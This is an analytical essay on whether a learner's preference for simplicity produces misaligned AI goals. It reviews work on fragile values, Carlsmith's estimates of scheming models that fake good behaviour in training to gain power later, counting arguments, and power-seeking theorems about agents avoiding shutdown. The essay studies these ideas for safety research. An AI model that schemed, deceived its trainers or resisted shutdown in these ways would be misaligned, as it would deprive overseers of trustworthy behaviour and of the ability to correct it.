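A preference for simplicity leads a learner away from the intended behaviour only if that behaviour is more complex, for that learner, than an alternative that fits the training data almost as well. The result is dangerous only if the alternative is also harmful. People who expect this to happen usually cite the complexity of human values.

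### Complex values and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is the usual source for the claim that human values are complex. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2007 essay of his for the point that acting on these values may require many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. In 2009 he added that value is fragile. As Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, if someone modifies an accurate description of human values and optimises the world for the modified version, the resulting world will not be valuable by the original standard.

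The complexity of human values affects which solution a learner settles on, while their fragility affects how much harm results from learning them slightly wrong. These properties are separate. A photograph takes millions of bits to describe, but it is still recognisable after a few thousand of them change. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, but it is useless with one digit wrong.

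Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine training data equivalent to a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together determine a single best way to behave. They expect a specification of that length to allow shortcuts, meaning simpler behaviour that complies with it on most training inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 10,000 rules and that exactly one of them applies to each training case. Each rule takes 100 bits to encode, and each case it applies to gives 2.54 bits of evidence for it, as in the noisy mazes. If the frequencies of the rules follow Zipf's law, a million cases are enough to learn only the 2,600 most common rules. The other 7,400 apply to about 14% of cases, and learning all of them takes nearly four million cases. After a million cases, the learner would follow the specification most of the time, but it would be more dangerous if the missing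 rules concerned weapons than if they concerned etiquette.

The same paper raises a second worry, about patterns that appear in the data because they exist in the world. Resources help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence, so a network may see resource-seeking throughout its training data and learn it thoroughly. In another example, Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", an AI system that has learned that people make comparatively poor decisions might sideline them without openly contradicting them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer no measurements for either case. A model can also learn a pattern without adopting it, just as it can predict that an ambitious character will seek money without seeking money itself.

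### A mathematical model of fragility

In the model of Cross and colleagues, researchers train an agent until its value function, which scores each state of the world, is similar enough to the human one. They then deploy the agent, which optimises with increasing power, concentrating probability on the states it scores highest. A value function is catastrophic if this process drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation.

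The simplest version has finitely many world states, scores from 0 to 1, and a limit on the share of states where the two functions differ. If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong score is enough to cause a catastrophe. The example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
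| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states and still causes the crash. If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all of those and at least one other (provided that people use at least three different scores).

When the world is continuous, no limit on disagreement is strict enough to rule out every function that matches the human one almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the state people consider worst. This holds even if the researchers allow only tiny differences in all but a tiny share of cases.

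These two proofs support fragility, but they give no reason to think that a preference for simplicity causes the failure. The catastrophic function is the intended human one with an exception added, so it takes slightly more bits to describe and would get less weight under a simplicity prior. Cross and colleagues accept that they have shown only that catastrophic functions exist. Estimating how likely these functions are would require adding a prior over value functions to the model. They write that a simplicity prior would be a natural choice, but that its probabilities depend on the choice of universal computer.

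A third version is closer to the problem of simplified solutions. Human value now depends on several attributes, and training guarantees that the agent prefers more of each, but the agent may trade them off differently than humans do. For any point on the frontier of possible outcomes, where one attribute can rise only if another falls, some agent of this kind will aim for that point. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

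How much people lose depends on the shape of the frontier. In another invented example, let m be the number of meals and s the satisfaction, on suitable scales, and let human value be √m + √s. The agent maximises 2m + s, which is simpler because it leaves out diminishing returns. If the frontier is a quarter circle, m² + s² = 1, the agent chooses m = 0.89 and s = 0.45, and human value is 4% below its maximum. If the frontier is the straight line m + s = 1, the agent chooses m = 1 and s = 0, and human value is 29% below its maximum.

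All these results concern the limit of unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the top one. If a harmful spike covers one state in a million and the agent picks evenly from the best 1% of states, it picks the spike once in 10,000 tries on average.

### The cost of a complex goal to a model that understands it

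A pretrained language model already represents many human concepts, so it may need little additional information to learn a value that takes a long time to spell out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates how much it would need. He considers scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so a schemer might have a much simpler goal than a model whose actual goal is the one its designers specified.

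Carlsmith begins with a deliberately high estimate. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts, each as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so a goal that leaves out honesty saves at most a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to imitate it, so the simpler goal can only save parameters by pointing to a different existing concept. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a 50-bit address can specify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

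More complex concepts might have longer addresses. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts on which pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, is number 125,355. Their addresses would take 4 and 17 bits. But he sees no strong reason why a concept that is hard to represent should also be hard to point to, and he doubts that anyone should rely on such a simplified model.

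Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simple solutions. It may favour them because a simple goal frees parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. Or it may favour simplicity directly. The size of the model is then irrelevant, and a prior that halves with every bit gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 against a solution that is 50 bits more complex. In the noisy mazes, about 2,000 examples would overcome those odds. In a network, 50 extra fixed weights would raise the LLC by 25, and with a loss gap of 0.001 nats the critical sample size would be about 317,000.

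If Carlsmith's estimate is right, ordinary amounts of data can outweigh the extra complexity of human values, as long as the intended goal and the simpler one lead to different answers on some of the examples. If both goals fit the data equally well, the 50-bit difference in complexity favors the simpler one decisively. Scheming may well be such a case, because a competent schemer gives the right answers throughout training. Carlsmith's main hope there is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, and he guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

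He also notes that if training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training would produce models with that goal even if every task had been about gold coins. He is sceptical of this. Perhaps concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, but then the specified goal has the same advantage.

The designers may not need a model to have human values. Carlsmith points out that the specified goal could be much simpler, such as collecting gold coins. Following instructions is a more useful goal, but the model could learn another simple goal instead. A language model presumably has a concept of what the user wants and another of what the user will approve of. Neither has to spell out the details of human values, so we can't use the complexity of those values to judge which is easier to adopt. Which one the model learns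 would depend mostly on how many training cases reward one and not the other.

### Whether a slightly wrong goal is a disaster

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from misalignment to catastrophe. He writes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, the system would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the disempowerment.

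In the tea example, whether the system would accept human disempowerment in exchange for more tea depends on whether the value it places on tea levels off. Suppose it scores disempowerment at −1,000 and each extra cup of tea at 0.001. A little over a million extra cups then outweigh disempowerment. If the total value of tea levels off at 10, no number of cups is enough. A value that never levels off may be simpler to describe, in which case a preference for simplicity could produce the dangerous version. Nobody has shown that networks represent values in either form.

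Thorstad also makes an empirical objection. It concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. He argues that no known case comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe. In the cases he describes, one agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, and another kept felling trees until it had caused deforestation. Many of the cases involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to narrow the range of errors. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

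He is right that these cases don't establish a catastrophic tendency. They are also poor evidence against one, because an agent in a small game can't do anything catastrophic, however wrong its goal is. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model has the relevant moral concepts, but not which concepts would guide a more powerful system's actions. A schemer would give the same answer.

### Counting the possible goals

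Another argument that an AI system will have harmful goals doesn't require any particular goal to be simple. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, gives its general form. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw will probably be an X. For a superintelligent system, the Ys are the few goals compatible with human survival.

Carlsmith discusses a version of the counting argument about schemers. He is unconvinced by the strict form, which treats all goals that lead to good training performance as equally likely. A neighbourhood may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that is weak evidence of where a resident eats if he might prefer Mexican food. Training could also overcome a large ratio. If schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 and each training step could halve the field, 100 steps would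 be enough. Carlsmith takes a looser form more seriously, though he admits it is unprincipled: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25% that a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods would be a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that get those 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, yet the network generalised. SGD normally avoids useless networks, though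 they exist and are often close to ones that generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. For example, dividing them into rain and no rain gives a 50% chance of rain. They also doubt that a network stores a goal separately from the rest of its behaviour. They think it learns many context-specific habits, some of which people describe as goals. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1%.

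Their parody defeats the strict counting argument. Several replies under the essay defend a weighted version, in which each goal counts in proportion to its prior probability. One commenter says that counting solutions and favoring simple ones amount to the same thing, since a short specification leaves many details open and each way of filling them in is another solution. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits, each rival takes 40, and all of them fit the data equally well. Each rival then has 1/1,024 of the intended goal's weight. A hundred rivals together have about 9% of the probability, and a million have 99.9%. So a learner that samples from its posterior can miss the intended goal even when that goal is the simplest, whereas a MAP learner would always choose it.

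The success of neural networks on new data does not show which of these situations holds. It excludes rules that fail nearly everywhere, but the corner rule also does well on new mazes. Another commenter cites a more relevant result from Langosco and colleagues. An agent in a computer game earned its reward by reaching a coin. Trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, it learned to run to that end. When a couple of per cent of the training levels had the coin somewhere else, the agent went for the coin. It learned none of the countless strange rules that would also have fitted those levels.

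A schemer would also have collected the coin in those levels. The commenter who defends the weighted argument says it assumes a system already capable of long-term planning and deception, which the game-playing agent was not. The commenter agrees that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting is negligible evidence for doom.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They argue that it implies training should prefer overfitting, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to everything outside its training set, which is simpler than generalising. But that network still has to get the training set right, and a table of the 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. A schemer needs no table, because it can work out the expected answers from what it knows about its training. Their stronger point is that "simple" often just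 means "probable", which makes "simple goals are more probable" true by definition. They also think the measured biases of networks count against scheming, for instance because networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

Thorstad criticises a related kind of counting in theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which people often cite as proof that AI systems will seek power. The theorems are about different ways of shuffling the rewards an agent attaches to states. Under most shufflings, the agent does better by keeping its options open, and shutdown is a single state that leaves no options. If an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown, then shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the shufflings.

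Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With 100 such states and nine others, the best state is in Dreamland in 92% of the ways to shuffle rewards among the states. If that means most agents would choose Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove. If it doesn't, counting states is also weak evidence about whether agents would avoid shutdown. The share of shufflings becomes a probability only with some account of how training picks among them, because an agent acts on the rewards it actually has.

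### Values that behaviour cannot reveal

Someone might hope to avoid writing down human values by having a system infer them from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't make this work. People make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, mistakes included. A person's policy π gives their action in every situation. A planner and a reward explain it if

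p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this true. Take a mouse that always reaches the cheese but makes needless detours. The natural explanation is that it wants cheese and plans badly. Other explanations predict exactly the same steps:

- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner produces these steps whatever the reward.
- The mouse wants to take precisely the steps it takes, and plans perfectly.
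- The mouse wants to avoid cheese, and its planner works against its own wishes.

Simplicity doesn't favour the natural explanation. A short program can compute the policy from a planner and a reward, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Explaining the mouse as wanting nothing, or as wanting every step it takes, needs only a few bits more than the policy, which is close to the minimum. Explaining it as hating cheese only requires adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward in the natural explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the shortest ones. These claims assume a reasonable description language, since in a contrived one the natural explanation could be the shortest.

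Observing for longer would not help, because the argument already assumes that the system knows the whole policy and can predict every action perfectly. The explanations therefore fit the data equally well, and the odds between them stay at their prior values. This is an identification problem, meaning that even complete data would not determine the answer. Observing a rational agent in enough environments removes some other ambiguities about rewards, but not necessarily this one.

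A mistake could be very harmful. A system that wrongly concluded the mouse hates cheese would try to help by keeping cheese away from it. More generally, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the maximum possible under some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem by itself, because answers are behaviour too, and a suitable planner could make every answer the opposite of the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation can't supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

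This result is separate from the claim that human values are complex. Without a normative assumption, people's behaviour does not determine their values, so an objective of predicting behaviour can't be correct for learning values. A language model may have learned from text how people ordinarily attribute wishes and mistakes to one another. If so, its designers could train it to use that concept, which might be as easy to point to as Carlsmith suggests. They would still be supplying the normative assumption by choosing ordinary human judgement as the standard.

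### What researchers could measure

Carlsmith's 50 parameters are a thought experiment, but researchers could test the idea behind them by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model to pursue different targets, some simple and some complex. They could record how many examples each target needs and how far the weights move. If both barely increase with the complexity of the target, the complexity of human values is a weak reason for concern. If both increase steeply, a model trained on a long specification is likely to miss its rarer rules.

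To predict a particular failure, researchers need to compare two solutions, such as "what the user wants" and "what the user will approve of". They could train some models towards each, using extra examples that distinguish the two, then estimate the differences in LLC and in loss on the ordinary training data. If LLC estimates for large models become accurate enough, even the sign of the LLC difference would show whether a preference for simplicity helps or hurts the intended solution.

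The weighted counting argument depends on the total probability of all the harmful rivals, which researchers can estimate directly by repeating the training. As with test cases, 300 independent runs without a harmful model would put the true rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That many runs may be practical for fine-tuning, but not for training large models from scratch. The method also works only for harm that tests can detect, so it would miss a schemer unless researchers could examine the model's internals.

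Researchers could test fragility by taking the imperfect value functions that training produces, optimising for them harder and harder, and tracking the true value. Thorstad's view would gain support if the true value usually levelled off a little below its maximum. If the true value often collapsed after closely matching the learned value for a long time, that would suggest that training can produce functions like those Cross and colleagues construct. Researchers could run this test now in simulated worlds, where they choose the true value function. For human values they would need a substitute, such as careful human judges, whose mistakes would limit how far they could push the optimisation.
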